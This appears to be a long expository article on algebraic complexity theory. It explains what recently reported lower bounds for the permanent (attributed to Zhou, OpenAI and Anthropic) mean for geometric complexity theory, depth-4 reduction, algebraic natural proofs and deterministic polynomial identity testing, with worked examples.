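The determinant's orbit closure is the set of common solutions of polynomial equations in the coefficients. The November bounds show that the padded permanent lies outside it for every polynomial m and all large n, so in each case at least one of these equations fails for the padded permanent and separates it from the determinant.

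The proofs do not give the separating equations. Zhou's proof compares quantities that are not polynomials in the coefficients, so one cannot read an equation directly off its inequality. Explicit equations are known for weaker bounds. Landsberg, Manivel and Ressayre obtained theirs from the low rank of the determinant's Hessian at its zeros, but those equations give only a lower bound of n²/2. Research on algebraic natural proofs concerns how hard the separating equations are to compute.

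The existence of a separating equation does not imply a multiplicity obstruction either. Suppose that some type occurs five times among all functions of a certain degree. Two independent copies might vanish on the determinant's orbit closure, leaving a multiplicity of 3, while four vanish on the padded permanent's orbit closure, leaving a multiplicity of 1. One of the copies that vanish on the determinant's orbit closure can still be nonzero on the padded permanent's, and so separate the two. But containment requires only that the determinant's multiplicity be at least as large as the padded permanent's, which it is here, so comparing the multiplicities does not rule containment out.

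Multiplicities count how many copies survive but don't identify which ones. The permanent and the determinant may therefore have many separating equations but no multiplicity obstruction. Now that the separation is proved, the search for obstructions can no longer fail because the separation itself is false.

### The program after November

The first major conjecture of geometric complexity theory is thus true, but the proofs did not come from the program. Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and he declines to predict what this means for the program's future. Aaronson notes that both papers of 23 November bypass the program and prove the lower bound more directly.

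Zhou's proof is geometric in a different sense, since its price inequality concerns distances between points. The proof does not use the multiplicities or the symmetries of the permanent.

Mulmuley and Sohoni also proposed orbit-closure problems for P versus NP, which the November theorems leave open. A method for finding obstructions could still matter there, although the 2016 theorem is a reason not to rely on the simplest kind.

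In 2013 Bürgisser and Ikenmeyer used occurrence obstructions to prove a lower bound of 3m²/2 − 2 on the border rank of m×m matrix multiplication, which is the number of multiplications needed to approximate the product arbitrarily closely. OpenAI's theorem that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4 now gives a larger bound for every m ≥ 2. The theorem implies that the asymptotic rank is m^(9/4), and border rank is never smaller than asymptotic rank. For 10×10 matrices, this raises the lower bound from 148 to 178.

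Related rank methods also apply to sums of powers. Gesmundo and Landsberg studied how many powers of linear expressions it takes to approach a polynomial. They used Koszul flattenings, which turn a polynomial into a larger matrix than ordinary partial derivatives do, and obtained the first explicit sequence of polynomials with lower bounds that partial derivatives cannot prove.

The boundary of the determinant's orbit closure consists of the limits that lie outside the orbit. Sheshadri shows that this boundary has at least 2 separate components for n = 3, at least 8 for n = 10 and at least 84 for n = 100. For n = 3, one component comes from the polynomial f above and another from the determinant of a matrix whose diagonal entries add up to 0. The second polynomial is still exactly a 3×3 determinant, but only eight of the matrix's entries are independent. Sheshadri also proves that if a polynomial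 on the boundary depends on all n² variables in every coordinate system, any matrix whose determinant equals it exactly must have at least n + 2 rows.

Fixed-width branching programs can also compute more polynomials when limits are allowed. *Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity* (Guttenberg, Lhote and colleagues, 2026) considers products of d matrices with linear entries, where the first is a row, the last is a column and the others have size w×w. For every w ≥ 2 and d ≥ 3, it gives an explicit polynomial in any number of variables from 2w + 7 up that is a limit of such products but cannot be written as one.

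Guttenberg and colleagues also compare the permanent and the determinant under a restricted set of substitutions, namely all products of finitely many chosen matrices. They call two polynomials equivalent if substitutions from the closure of this set convert each into the other. For every n ≥ 3, they choose the matrices so that the limits of the n×n determinant form finitely many equivalence classes and those of the n×n permanent form infinitely many. Some limits of the permanent are therefore not limits of the determinant. The result compares matrices of equal size, so it gives no bound on m, but its proof counts equivalence classes, whereas Mulmuley and Sohoni would compare multiplicities.

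## What becomes of the work on shallow circuits and of the known barriers?

Besides geometric complexity theory, another plan for proving Valiant's conjecture was to study shallow circuits, which have only a few layers of operations. Each layer may add or multiply any number of earlier results at once, and the number of layers is the circuit's depth. One can flatten any circuit to a small depth with a limited increase in size, so a lower bound for shallow circuits that exceeds this increase gives a lower bound for circuits of every depth. Separately, researchers studied whether the usual methods could prove such strong bounds.

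### Flattening a circuit to depth 4

Computational Complexity notes that one can convert every VP circuit to depth O((log n)²) while keeping its size polynomial. Converting to constant depth requires a larger increase in size.

A depth-4 circuit adds products of sums of products. One entry of the product of 100 matrices of size 2×2, written out as a sum over paths, has 2^99 products. If we cut the chain into ten blocks of ten matrices, each entry of a block is a sum of 2^9 products, and the final entry is a sum of 2^9 products of ten block entries. Only 36 different block entries occur, so this depth-4 circuit has 36·2^9 + 2^9 = 18,944 products.

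The balanced decomposition behind the November bounds does the same for any circuit. Suppose a circuit with s operations computes a polynomial of degree n, and every intermediate result has terms of only one degree. The walk from the output towards the inputs gives a sum of at most s products g·h, with both factors of degree between n/3 and 2n/3. Here g is an intermediate result of the circuit, and h is the sum, over all walks that end at g, of the products of everything set aside on the way. A circuit can compute h by following the walks downwards, with a constant number of extra operations per step. Both g and h therefore have circuits of size at most a constant times s, and they can be split again.

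We keep splitting factors until none has degree above some limit t. Each split leaves factors of degree more than t/3, so a final product has fewer than 3n/t factors and comes from fewer than 3n/t splits. Each split multiplies the number of products by at most s times a fixed power of n. Each final factor has degree at most t, so for a polynomial in n² variables, such as the permanent, it has at most n^(2t) terms. With t = √n, the depth-4 circuit has size 2^O(√n·log s).

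Manindra Agrawal and V. Vinay started this line of work in 2008 by showing that a polynomial whose degree is proportional to its number of variables has depth-4 circuits of subexponential size if it has any circuits of subexponential size. Pascal Koiran then showed that if the permanent had polynomial-size circuits, it would have depth-4 circuits of size n^O(√n·log n). In 2013 Sébastien Tavenas removed the logarithm from the exponent, reducing the bound to n^O(√n).

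### How strong a depth-4 bound would have been enough

If the permanent had circuits of polynomial size, it would have depth-4 circuits of size n^(a√n) for some constant a. A depth-4 lower bound above n^(a√n) for every constant a would therefore have proved VP ≠ VNP. For n = 10,000, n^√n is about 2^1,329. Ryser's formula, a depth-3 circuit for the permanent, is far larger, with about 2^10,000 products, so it did not rule out such a bound.

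For larger s, choosing t of order √(n·log s/log n) works better and gives a depth-4 circuit of size 2^O(√(n·log s·log n)). Therefore, if every depth-4 circuit for the permanent has size at least 2^L, every circuit for it needs at least 2^Ω(L²/(n·log n)) operations, provided that L is large enough for this bound to exceed n.

| Depth-4 lower bound for the permanent | Resulting bound for all circuits |
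|---|---|
| n^(a√n) for every constant a | superpolynomial |
| 2^Ω(√n·(log n)^(3/2)/log log n) | 2^Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²), as on 24 November |
| 2^(√n·(log n)^a) for every constant a | above every quasi-polynomial |
| 2^Ω(n^(3/4)) | 2^Ω(√n/log n) |
| 2^Ω(n) | 2^Ω(n/log n) |

The last three rows list what the route could still give. State sums with few points have circuits of quasi-polynomial size, which limits the bounds they can give. Depth reduction has no such limit, and a strong enough depth-4 bound would give an exponential lower bound for the permanent. The November theorems don't help here because the bounds they give for depth-4 circuits are far below n^√n.

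By 2014 the lower bounds obtained by this route had reached the threshold but not exceeded it. Ankit Gupta, Pritish Kamath, Neeraj Kayal and Ramprasad Saptharishi had proved that depth-4 circuits of the special form produced by the reduction need size 2^Ω(√n) to compute the permanent. The exponent was too small by a factor of order log n. Kayal, Chandan Saha and Saptharishi then proved a lower bound of n^Ω(√n) for another polynomial in VNP.

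Mrinal Kumar and Shubhangi Saraf proved the same bound for a product of n matrices of polynomial size, for circuits in which each intermediate result has terms of only one degree. This matrix product is in VP, so the flattening procedure gives it depth-4 circuits of size n^O(√n). The procedure is therefore optimal up to the constant in the exponent. The route stalled because a method that gives the same bounds for matrix products as for the permanent can't prove bounds above the threshold.

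### Constant depth without further restrictions

In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Tavenas proved the first superpolynomial lower bounds for circuits of every constant depth, without restricting the degrees of intermediate results. Such a circuit needs size at least w^(d^c) to compute one entry of a product of d matrices of size w×w, where d is at most about log w. The number c > 0 depends only on the depth and shrinks quickly as the depth grows. The original proof required characteristic zero or a large characteristic, but Michael Forbes later extended the bounds to all other fields. As recently as October, *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) counted them among the strongest unconditional lower bounds for algebraic circuits.

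The proof first converts the circuit so that every intermediate result contains at most one variable from each group. This multiplies the size by d^O(d), so d has to stay small. It then compares the rank of a flattening with the largest rank its format allows, using groups of unequal size.

For example, let two groups of 8 variables index the rows of a matrix and three groups of 4 variables index the columns. The matrix is 64×64, so its rank can be 64. Suppose instead that the polynomial is a product of two factors that divide the five groups between them. If one factor has a group of 8 and a group of 4, its rank is at most 4. The other factor has a group of 8 and two groups of 4, so its rank is at most 8, and the product has rank at most 32. No other division does better, because no smaller selection of the groups gives a square matrix. With more factors the maximum rank is lower still,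 falling to 1 for five factors.

The unequal sizes let one cut work against many different products, whereas the November proofs need weights that cover all cuts. The method can't work for general circuits, because matrix products have small general circuits.

Both kinds of bound apply to the permanent. Cutting a chain of d matrices into √d blocks gives a depth-4 circuit of size w^O(√d), so c is at most ½ from depth 4 onwards. When d is of order log w, the method therefore yields a lower bound of at most 2^O((log n)^(3/2)) for the permanent. OpenAI's bound of 24 November is larger and holds at every depth.

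The 2021 theorem remains useful for polynomials in VP, where no superpolynomial lower bound for general circuits can exist. As Dawar and colleagues recount, it yields a depth hierarchy, in which some polynomials have much smaller circuits when more layers are allowed. They prove another hierarchy for circuits that respect the symmetries of a matrix. For every depth Δ, they give polynomials that need such circuits to have size n^Ω(log n) at depth Δ but only O(n^(Δ+2)) at depth 2Δ + 3.

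Symmetric circuits for the permanent must also have exponential size, while the determinant has symmetric circuits of polynomial size. An asymmetric circuit for the permanent could still be much smaller.

### The natural proofs barrier

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified a common pattern in lower-bound proofs for Boolean circuits, which compute with true and false instead of numbers. Chatterjee, Kumar and colleagues, in *On the Existence of Algebraic Natural Proofs*, describe it as a property of functions that meets three conditions:

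- No function with small circuits has the property.
- A computer can check the property from the function's table of values, in time polynomial in the length of the table. For a function of 20 bits, the table has 1,048,576 entries.
- At least a fraction 2^(−O(n)) of all functions of n bits have it.

Such a property would let an efficient test distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones, because a noticeable fraction of random functions have it and pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits, never do. But no efficient test can distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones. So if strong pseudorandom functions exist, as most cryptographers believe, proofs of this kind cannot establish superpolynomial bounds for general Boolean circuits.

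The algebraic version replaces the property with a polynomial P in the coefficients of other polynomials. A polynomial of degree at most d in n variables has N = C(n+d, n) coefficients, or 184,756 when n = d = 10. A nonzero P is an equation for a class if it vanishes on the coefficients of every polynomial in the class. For example, b² − 4ac vanishes whenever ax² + bx + c is a square. A lower-bound proof is algebraically natural if it provides equations in VP, with size and degree polynomial in N. The third Boolean condition holds automatically, since a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point.

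Rank methods fit this description because the subdeterminants that vanish when the rank is low have small circuits. According to *Lower Bounds from Succinct Hitting Sets* (2023), almost every algebraic lower bound known at the time led to such equations.

*Towards an algebraic natural proofs barrier via polynomial identity testing* (2017), by Grochow, Kumar, Saks and Saraf, and independent work by Forbes, Shpilka and Volk set up the barrier. According to *Variety Membership Testing, Algebraic Natural Proofs, and Geometric Complexity Theory* (2019), either a class has efficient equations or its members form a succinct hitting set, meaning that every nonzero polynomial P with small circuits is nonzero on the coefficients of some member. A succinct hitting set plays the role that pseudorandom functions play in the Boolean case.

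But cryptography provides no such evidence here. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk found succinct hitting sets for several restricted classes, for which superpolynomial lower bounds were already known. In October 2026, *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* still listed as an open problem whether any compelling assumption rules out efficient equations for VP.

### Equations for VNP

Chatterjee and colleagues found evidence in both directions. Over every finite field, both VP and VNP have efficient equations. In characteristic zero, the same is true of the polynomials in each class whose coefficients are −1, 0 or 1, such as the permanent and the determinant.

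Over a finite field, the idea is to choose a small set of points such that every nonzero easy polynomial f is nonzero at one or more of them. Such a set exists because there are only finitely many easy polynomials of a given size. If the points lie in a field with Q elements, then f(a)^(Q−1) is 1 when f(a) ≠ 0 and 0 otherwise. The product of the factors 1 − f(a)^(Q−1) over all chosen points a, multiplied by one coefficient of f, therefore vanishes for every easy f, including the zero polynomial. It isn't zero everywhere, because there are fewer points than coefficients and so some nonzero f vanishes at all the points.

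This argument only uses a count of the easy polynomials, so it also works for VNP, which doesn't contain too many polynomials either. The equations for VNP vanish on the permanent, so they can't separate the permanent from VP. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that a natural proof of VP ≠ VNP would have to use properties of its equations beyond their size and degree.

With unrestricted coefficients in characteristic zero, the answer for VNP changes if the permanent is hard enough. Kumar, Ramya and colleagues (2020), in *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it*, assume that the m×m permanent needs circuits of size 2^(m^ε) for some fixed ε > 0. They prove that VNP then has no efficient equations. Their proof uses a known generator whose outputs are many permanents with few entries in common, and no small circuit P vanishes on all its output vectors. They attach each permanent as a coefficient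 to a different product of variables y:

F(y) = Σ (product of variables y belonging to S) · per(entries in S),

summed over an exponentially large collection of sets S. VNP allows sums of this length, so F is in VNP, and P can't vanish on the coefficients of every such F. The sum need not have small circuits, which is why the proof doesn't carry over to VP.

### Are the November bounds strong enough?

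The lower bounds are not strong enough for the theorem as stated. The argument requires the permanent's circuit size to exceed every fixed power of N, while the order of the permanents can grow only polynomially in n. For polynomials of degree n in n variables, N is about 4ⁿ, which is more than 2^2,000,000 at n = 2^20. For the same n, even with permanents of order n^10, the formula from 24 November with constant 1 gives a lower bound of only about 2^685.

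However, the bound of 24 November is enough for very low degrees. When d is small, a polynomial of degree d in n variables has about N = n^d coefficients, so the permanent's circuit size has to exceed every power of N. The logarithm of the bound is of order (log n)²/(log log n)², and log N is about d·log n, so the condition holds whenever d grows more slowly than log n/(log log n)².

The construction then works as before. It lists the numbers of the d variables in a product and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial q of degree below d over a finite field with slightly more than n elements. The set S consists of the positions (x, q(x)) in a table, and two different sets share fewer than d positions. For d = √(log n), rounded down, it follows unconditionally that VNP has no efficient equations in characteristic zero.

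Equations exist at these degrees, because N grows faster than every polynomial in n, but circuits of size polynomial in N can't compute them. So if the polynomials of the same degrees in VP have efficient equations, at least one of those equations is nonzero on a polynomial in VNP, which would give an algebraically natural proof of VP ≠ VNP. No one yet knows whether VP has efficient equations in characteristic zero.

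### Does diagonalization avoid the barrier?

Aaronson writes that diagonalization "should let these arguments evade the infamous natural proofs barrier". This is a good explanation in the Boolean setting, because a diagonalization singles out one function and so need not provide a property that random functions share.

The explanation carries over only partly to the algebraic setting. There, the limits of polynomials with small circuits are the common zeros of a set of equations. If a lower bound also covers these limits, the hard polynomial must violate at least one of the equations, and almost all other polynomials violate it too. OpenAI's paper of 23 November proves such a bound, so its proof can fail to be natural only if the equations are hard to compute, and nobody has determined whether they are.

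This type of barrier doesn't exist over finite fields, because VP has efficient equations there. In characteristic zero the barrier may exist, but there is no strong evidence that it does. Diagonalization also isn't essential for proving VP ≠ VNP. Zhou derives a superpolynomial bound directly from the price inequality for complete graphs, without comparing the state sums with a list of circuits. That inequality resembles a rank argument, but it isn't a polynomial condition on the coefficients. If someone found efficient equations that express it, Zhou's proof would become natural and would show that VP has efficient equations over every field.

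Aaronson also expects that the proofs avoid an algebraic form of the relativization barrier, but doesn't yet know how to explain this. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay established the Boolean form in 1975. They considered computers that can call an oracle, a subroutine that answers certain questions in one step, and showed that P and NP are equal with some oracles and different with others. A proof that works unchanged with every oracle therefore can't settle P versus NP. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this result doesn't apply directly to algebraic computation.

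An algebraic version would need circuits with an additional kind of gate. *Parameterized Valiant's Classes* (2019) defines gates that compute a chosen polynomial g in a single operation, but it uses them to compare the difficulty of polynomials, not to establish a barrier. A barrier would require a g that makes VP and VNP equal when both can use gates for g.

The balanced decomposition fails for circuits with such gates. Its walk requires every operation to be an addition or a multiplication, so that a result of high degree always has a factor of at least half that degree. A gate for g can produce a polynomial of high degree with no factors at all. If g is a state sum, a circuit can compute the polynomial that Zhou proves hard in one operation. Zhou's proof therefore depends on what the gates do, which a relativizing proof cannot. In the two proofs of 23 November, the rank argument is probably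 the step that depends on this, since diagonalization usually works just as well with oracles.

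## Can polynomial identities now be tested without randomness?

Identity testing means deciding whether a given arithmetic circuit computes the zero polynomial. Fast randomized algorithms have existed since the late 1970s, but in early November 2026 *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* still described the best deterministic algorithms for general circuits as exponential. Over the rational numbers, the new lower bounds for the permanent now give a deterministic test for circuits whose size and degree are polynomial in n. It runs in subexponential time, meaning less than 2^(n^ε) for every fixed ε > 0 and all sufficiently large n. Whether a polynomial-time test exists is still open.

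### Testing at random points

Expanding a polynomial shows whether it is zero, but (1 + x₁)·…·(1 + x₁₀₀) expands into 2^100 terms. The randomized test instead evaluates the circuit at a random point. A nonzero value proves that the polynomial is not zero, but a nonzero polynomial can also evaluate to zero at some points. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if we choose each coordinate independently and uniformly from a finite set S, a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d is zero at the chosen point with probability at most d/|S|.

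For example, let f = x² − y² − 9x + 9y and S = {0, …, 9}. Since f = (x − y)(x + y − 9), it is zero at the ten points where x = y and the ten where x + y = 9. No point is in both groups, because x + y is even when x = y. So f is zero at 20 of the 100 points, which is the lemma's limit of 2/10.

The proof is by induction on the number of variables. A polynomial in one variable has at most d roots. With more variables, let x₁^k be the highest power of x₁ in f, and let g be its coefficient, which has degree at most d − k in the other variables. By induction, g evaluates to zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If it does not, at most k values of x₁ make f zero, which adds at most k/|S|. The total is at most d/|S|.

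With 1,000·d elements in S, one evaluation fails with probability at most 1/1,000, and ten independent evaluations all fail with probability at most 10^−30. If the field has too few elements, the test can use points from a larger field that contains it. Over the integers, the test computes modulo a random prime to keep the numbers small.

The lemma also gives a deterministic test. If S has d + 1 elements, a nonzero f cannot be zero at every point with coordinates in S, so checking all (d+1)^n points is enough. For degree 2, this takes 9 points with two variables but about 5·10^47 with 100 variables. To speed up the test, one can try to replace the n variables with expressions in far fewer variables, without turning any nonzero polynomial into zero.

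### How a hard polynomial reduces the number of variables

In 2004 Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed that a polynomial without small circuits makes such a replacement possible. Their construction uses a hard polynomial p in m variables and a set of new variables y₁, …, y_ℓ, called the seed. It replaces each variable x(i) of the circuit with p evaluated at its own selection of m seed variables. The selections may overlap, so ℓ can be much smaller than n.

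The method fails if p is too easy. Let p be the product of two variables, and substitute

x₁ = y₁y₃, x₂ = y₂y₄, x₃ = y₁y₄, x₄ = y₂y₃.

The nonzero polynomial x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ then becomes zero. Kabanets and Impagliazzo proved that any such failure leads to a small circuit for p:

1. Make the substitutions one at a time. At some step, substituting for a variable x(i) turns a nonzero polynomial into zero. In the example, the first three substitutions give y₁y₂y₃y₄ − y₁y₄x₄, and the fourth gives zero.
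2. Keep x(i) and the m seed variables selected for it, and fix all other variables at constants that leave the polynomial before this step nonzero. In the example, y₁ = y₄ = 1 leaves y₂y₃ − x₄.
3. Write out the copies of p that earlier steps substituted. Each now depends only on the seed variables that its selection shares with the selection for x(i). If selections share few variables, these copies have few terms, so the whole polynomial still has a small circuit.
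4. The polynomial becomes zero when x(i) = p, so x(i) − p is one of its factors. Erich Kaltofen proved in the 1980s that the factors of a polynomial with a small circuit also have small circuits, with size polynomial in the original size and degree. Setting x(i) to 0 in this factor and changing the sign gives a small circuit for p.

In the example, the factor is the whole polynomial up to sign. In general one has to extract it, which can be done with Newton's method for finding roots. For instance, x² − 1 − 2y − y² has the factor x − (1 + y). At y = 0, one root is x = 1. A Newton step from there gives 1 − (1 − 1 − 2y − y²)/2 = 1 + y + y²/2, and dropping the terms above degree 1 leaves p = 1 + y.

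If p has no circuit as small as the one this argument would produce, the substitution keeps every nonzero polynomial in the class nonzero. An algorithm can then test whether a polynomial in the class is zero by making the substitution and evaluating the result at every point of a grid in the seed variables.

To keep overlaps small, each selection takes the positions (a, q(a)) in a table, where q is a polynomial over a finite field, as in the construction for equations of VNP. If 20 seed variables fill a table with four columns and five rows, the polynomials of degree at most 2 give 125 selections, and any two share at most two variables. For a circuit of degree 2, the grid shrinks from about 4·10^59 points to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. This example only illustrates the counting, since no polynomial in four variables of degree at most 1 in each is hard enough to guarantee the test. In general,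 a seed of order m² is enough, so order k⁴ suffices for k×k permanents, which have k² variables.

### The running times from the November bounds

To test circuits of size polynomial in n, the construction needs a permanent that requires circuits larger than n^c, where c depends on the size and degree of the circuit being tested and on the overhead of factoring. Anthropic's lower bound of 2^Ω((log k)^(4/3)) for the k×k permanent exceeds n^c once log k is at least a constant times (log n)^(3/4), so k = 2^O((log n)^(3/4)) is large enough. The seed length is of order k⁴, which is also 2^O((log n)^(3/4)).

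The permanent has degree 1 in each of its variables, so the substituted polynomial has degree at most d in each seed variable. The grid therefore has (d+1)^ℓ points. With d polynomial in n, that is

2^(2^O((log n)^(3/4)))

points. Evaluating the permanents with Ryser's formula takes about 2^k operations each and does not change the form of the bound. The inner expression is smaller than n^ε for every ε > 0 and large n, which makes the running time subexponential.

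The same calculation works for the other bounds. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

| Lower bound for the k×k permanent | Order k needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2^Ω((log k)^(5/4)), OpenAI, 23 November | 2^O((log n)^(4/5)) | 2^(2^O((log n)^(4/5))) |
| 2^Ω((log k)^(4/3)), Anthropic, 23 November | 2^O((log n)^(3/4)) | 2^(2^O((log n)^(3/4))) |
| 2^Ω((log k)²/(log log k)²), OpenAI, 24 November | 2^O(√(log n)·log log n) | 2^(2^O(√(log n)·log log n)) |
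| 2^Ω(k), not proved | O(log n) | 2^O((log n)^5) |

Aaronson and Fortnow, on Computational Complexity, don't mention these running times. They follow from the 2004 construction, but only under certain conditions.

The field should have characteristic zero. In characteristic 3, for example, x³ − p³ equals (x − p)³, so factoring may produce only a circuit for p³. The November theorems show that p is hard, but this does not immediately rule out a small circuit for p³.

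The degree must be polynomial in n, because the size of the grid and the time needed for factoring both grow with it. Even at low degree, repeated squaring can produce very large numbers, such as 2 to the power 2^s after s operations. To bound the number of bit operations as well as arithmetic operations, one can require the circuit's formal degree, which counts each constant as having degree 1, to be polynomial.

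The other conditions hold without further restrictions. Step 2 fixes variables at constants that nobody has to find, and the November theorems cover circuits with arbitrary constants from the field. The theorems also hold for every large k, so the test works for every large n, whereas VP ≠ VNP alone would guarantee a subexponential test only for infinitely many n. The constants hidden in the bounds are unknown, but a slightly larger k makes up for this. For instance, with log k = (log n)^(3/4)·log log n, one algorithm handles every polynomial size bound once n is large enough.

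Before November, deterministic subexponential tests existed only for restricted circuits. *Derandomize PIT one class up*, a web page last checked in August 2026, lists constant-depth circuits as the record. The test for those circuits uses the 2021 constant-depth lower bounds in the same way that the new test uses the bounds for the permanent. In October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) added a proof that computations with logarithmic memory do not need randomness. This proof does not settle identity testing, because nobody knows how to evaluate general circuits in so little memory.

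The new test has no practical use. Under Anthropic's bound, the seed has fewer variables than the original polynomial only when n is above 2^256, assuming that all hidden constants are 1 and the seed has exactly k⁴ variables. Under the bound of 24 November, with the same assumptions, n must be above 2^1,024.

### Why polynomial time needs much stronger bounds

An exponential lower bound for the permanent would make the test quasi-polynomial, as in the last row of the table, but not polynomial. A different polynomial would not remove this limit. A polynomial in m variables with degree at most 1 in each has at most 2^m terms, so it has a circuit of size about 2^m. To be hard for circuits of size n, it needs at least about log n variables, and the seed must be at least that long. For circuits of degree n, the grid then has at least about n^(log n) points.

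Other constructions might do better, but a polynomial-time test that only evaluates the circuit at a fixed list of points would imply a very strong lower bound. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* traces this observation to Heintz and Schnorr in 1980 and Agrawal in 2005. Suppose a list of n^a points is enough for all circuits of size n, and let m be slightly above a·log n. Then some nonzero polynomial in m variables, with degree at most 1 in each, is zero at every point on the list. This is because the points give n^a linear equations for the polynomial's 2^m coefficients, and there are more coefficients than equations. With 1,000 points, for example, ten variables are enough, because they give 1,024 coefficients.

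The solution cannot have a circuit of size n, which is about 2^(m/a), because the test would then wrongly classify it as zero. Solving linear equations would therefore give a polynomial whose circuit size is exponential in its number of variables. The November bounds are only quasi-polynomial in the number of variables.

One proposed route to a polynomial-time test uses polynomials in a single variable. The polynomial (x + 1)^100 is the fourth power of (x + 1)^25, which has 26 terms. In *Lower-bounding the sum of 4th-powers of univariates leads to derandomization and hardness*, Dutta and Saxena conjecture that adding several fourth powers cannot greatly reduce the number of monomials needed. If (x + 1)^d is written as a sum of fourth powers, and the number of powers grows more slowly than d, then the number of different monomials used should be at least a constant fraction of d. They prove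 that this would give a polynomial-time test from evaluations alone. It would also imply VP ≠ VNP under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but that separation no longer depends on the conjecture.

Another route is to find a list of test points for circuits with very few variables that is slightly shorter than the full grid. Known "bootstrapping" theorems turn such a list into one of nearly polynomial length for general circuits. The 2004 construction does not provide the shorter list, because for so few variables its seed would be longer than the list of variables it replaces.

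### From identity tests back to lower bounds

Kabanets and Impagliazzo also proved a result in the other direction. If a subexponential-time algorithm can test identities over the integers, even one that guesses a certificate and then checks it, then either the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits or some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size Boolean circuits. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

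*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* recounts that researchers took this theorem as a warning that a good test for general circuits was out of reach, and turned to restricted circuits. The statement about the permanent has been known to be true since November, so the theorem no longer implies anything about NEXP. It is also no longer a reason to think a fast test is out of reach, at least if the test can examine the circuit's structure as well as its values.

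In the paper, Chukhin, Gajulapalli, Golovnev and Mihajlin study how small an improvement in identity testing would still imply lower bounds. For polynomials of constant degree d in t variables over a fixed finite field, one can test a circuit of size s in time O(s·t^d) by computing all the coefficients. They reduce this to O(s·t^(d−1)) by evaluating the circuit only at points with at most d − 1 nonzero coordinates. Some nonzero polynomials, such as xy for d = 2, vanish at all these points, but they can be detected from their first derivatives. Saving any further factor t^ε would imply either a lower bound of N^(1+δ), for some δ > 0, on arithmetic circuits for the universal 3-SAT family or a nearly maximal lower bound for Boolean circuits.

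The argument encodes a Boolean function R as a polynomial. It divides the input bits of R into d blocks and assigns a variable to each possible setting of each block. Each assignment of the bits that makes R true gives a term, the product of the variables for its d block settings, and the polynomial is the sum of these terms. For example, if R has two input bits, each in its own block, and is true when exactly one of them is 1, the polynomial is x₁(0)·x₂(1) + x₁(1)·x₂(0). With 20 input bits in four equal blocks, the polynomial has only 128 variables and degree 4, but up to 2^20 terms. The polynomial is zero exactly when R is never true.

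If the universal family had small circuits, this polynomial would have a small circuit too. An algorithm could guess the circuit and check it by fixing one input of R at a time and using identity tests to compare the results. A final test would decide whether R is ever true, faster than trying all 2^n inputs. Ryan Williams's method converts such a speedup into a Boolean lower bound, here for NE. This is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in time 2^O(n). Some problem in NE would need Boolean circuits with more than 2^n/(2n) operations for infinitely many n.

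Over the integers, the paper achieves the necessary saving without any assumption. It uses the fact that a polynomial is zero exactly when the squares of its coefficients add up to zero, and this sum can often be computed without expanding the polynomial. For example, (2x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + 3y₂) has coefficients 2, 6, 1 and 3, whose squares add up to 50, but the same sum can be computed directly from the factors as (2² + 1²)(1² + 3²). For circuits computing polynomials in which every term has one variable from each of d blocks of m variables, a balanced decomposition like the one in Zhou's proof reduces the number of steps from about m^d to about m^(5d/6), ignoring factors polynomial in the circuit's size and the length of its coefficients. The paper concludes that either the lower bound for NE holds, or VP ≠ VNP holds over the integers for circuits whose only constants are 1 and −1.

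The paper also notes that the statement about VP and VNP follows from VP ≠ VNP over any single field. The November proofs therefore settle it, and the theorem no longer gives any information about NE. The same applies to the result about saving a factor t^ε, since the universal family contains the permanent and, in characteristic 2, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial. The lower bound for NE remains open. This argument cannot prove it because it assumes that the universal family has small circuits, which is now known to be false.

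The faster identity tests do not depend on that assumption and remain useful, as does a theorem that converts circuits for the permanent into proofs that 3-SAT formulas are unsatisfiable. If the N×N permanent has circuits of size s(N), a single message works for all unsatisfiable formulas with n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n. Given this message, a randomized checker can verify in time s(D·n)·n^D, for some constant D, that any such formula is unsatisfiable.

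The contrapositive of the theorem could give much stronger bounds than those of November. If no such checker runs in time 2^O(n/log n), the permanent needs circuits of size 2^Ω(N/log N) for infinitely many N. The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis already decides these formulas in time 2^O(n/√(log n)) without any message. A checker fast enough to rule out this route would have to reduce that exponent by a further factor of √(log n).

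## Does this say anything about computing permanents on ordinary computers?

The November theorems don't rule out a fast computer program for permanents. They concern circuits that compute the permanent as a polynomial by adding and multiplying. A program works with bits, so it can also compare numbers, inspect their digits and choose its next step accordingly. If the inputs are matrices of zeros and ones, it only has to give the right number for each matrix. Nobody knows whether a program can do this in polynomial time.

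### Different polynomials with the same values

The polynomials x² and x are different, but they have the same values over the two-element field, and over the rational numbers when x is restricted to 0 and 1. Similarly, the permanent of the 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc, and the different polynomial a²d + bc agrees with it on all 16 matrices of zeros and ones. The November lower bounds don't cover polynomials that differ from the permanent but agree with it on such matrices.

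A Boolean circuit for the permanent uses AND, OR and NOT gates and outputs the value in binary. For a 2×2 matrix of zeros and ones with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is 0, 1 or 2, so the output needs two binary digits. The last digit is ad + bc modulo 2, and the first is abcd, because the permanent is 2 only if all four entries are 1. For a matrix of any size, the last digit is easy to compute because the permanent equals the determinant modulo 2. Valiant showed in 1979 that for any fixed k, a program can find the last k digits in polynomial time.

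Zhou describes functions of N bits as polynomials over the two-element field with every x² replaced by x. Each function then corresponds to exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable. But the degree of a product is no longer the sum of the degrees of its factors. For example,

(x + yz + xyz)·(1 + yz + xyz)

has degree 6 as a formal polynomial. As a function of three bits it is just x, because all the other terms cancel once x², y² and z² become x, y and z. The decomposition behind the circuit lower bounds follows the degree from the output back to the inputs, and here the degree no longer limits what the factors can be.

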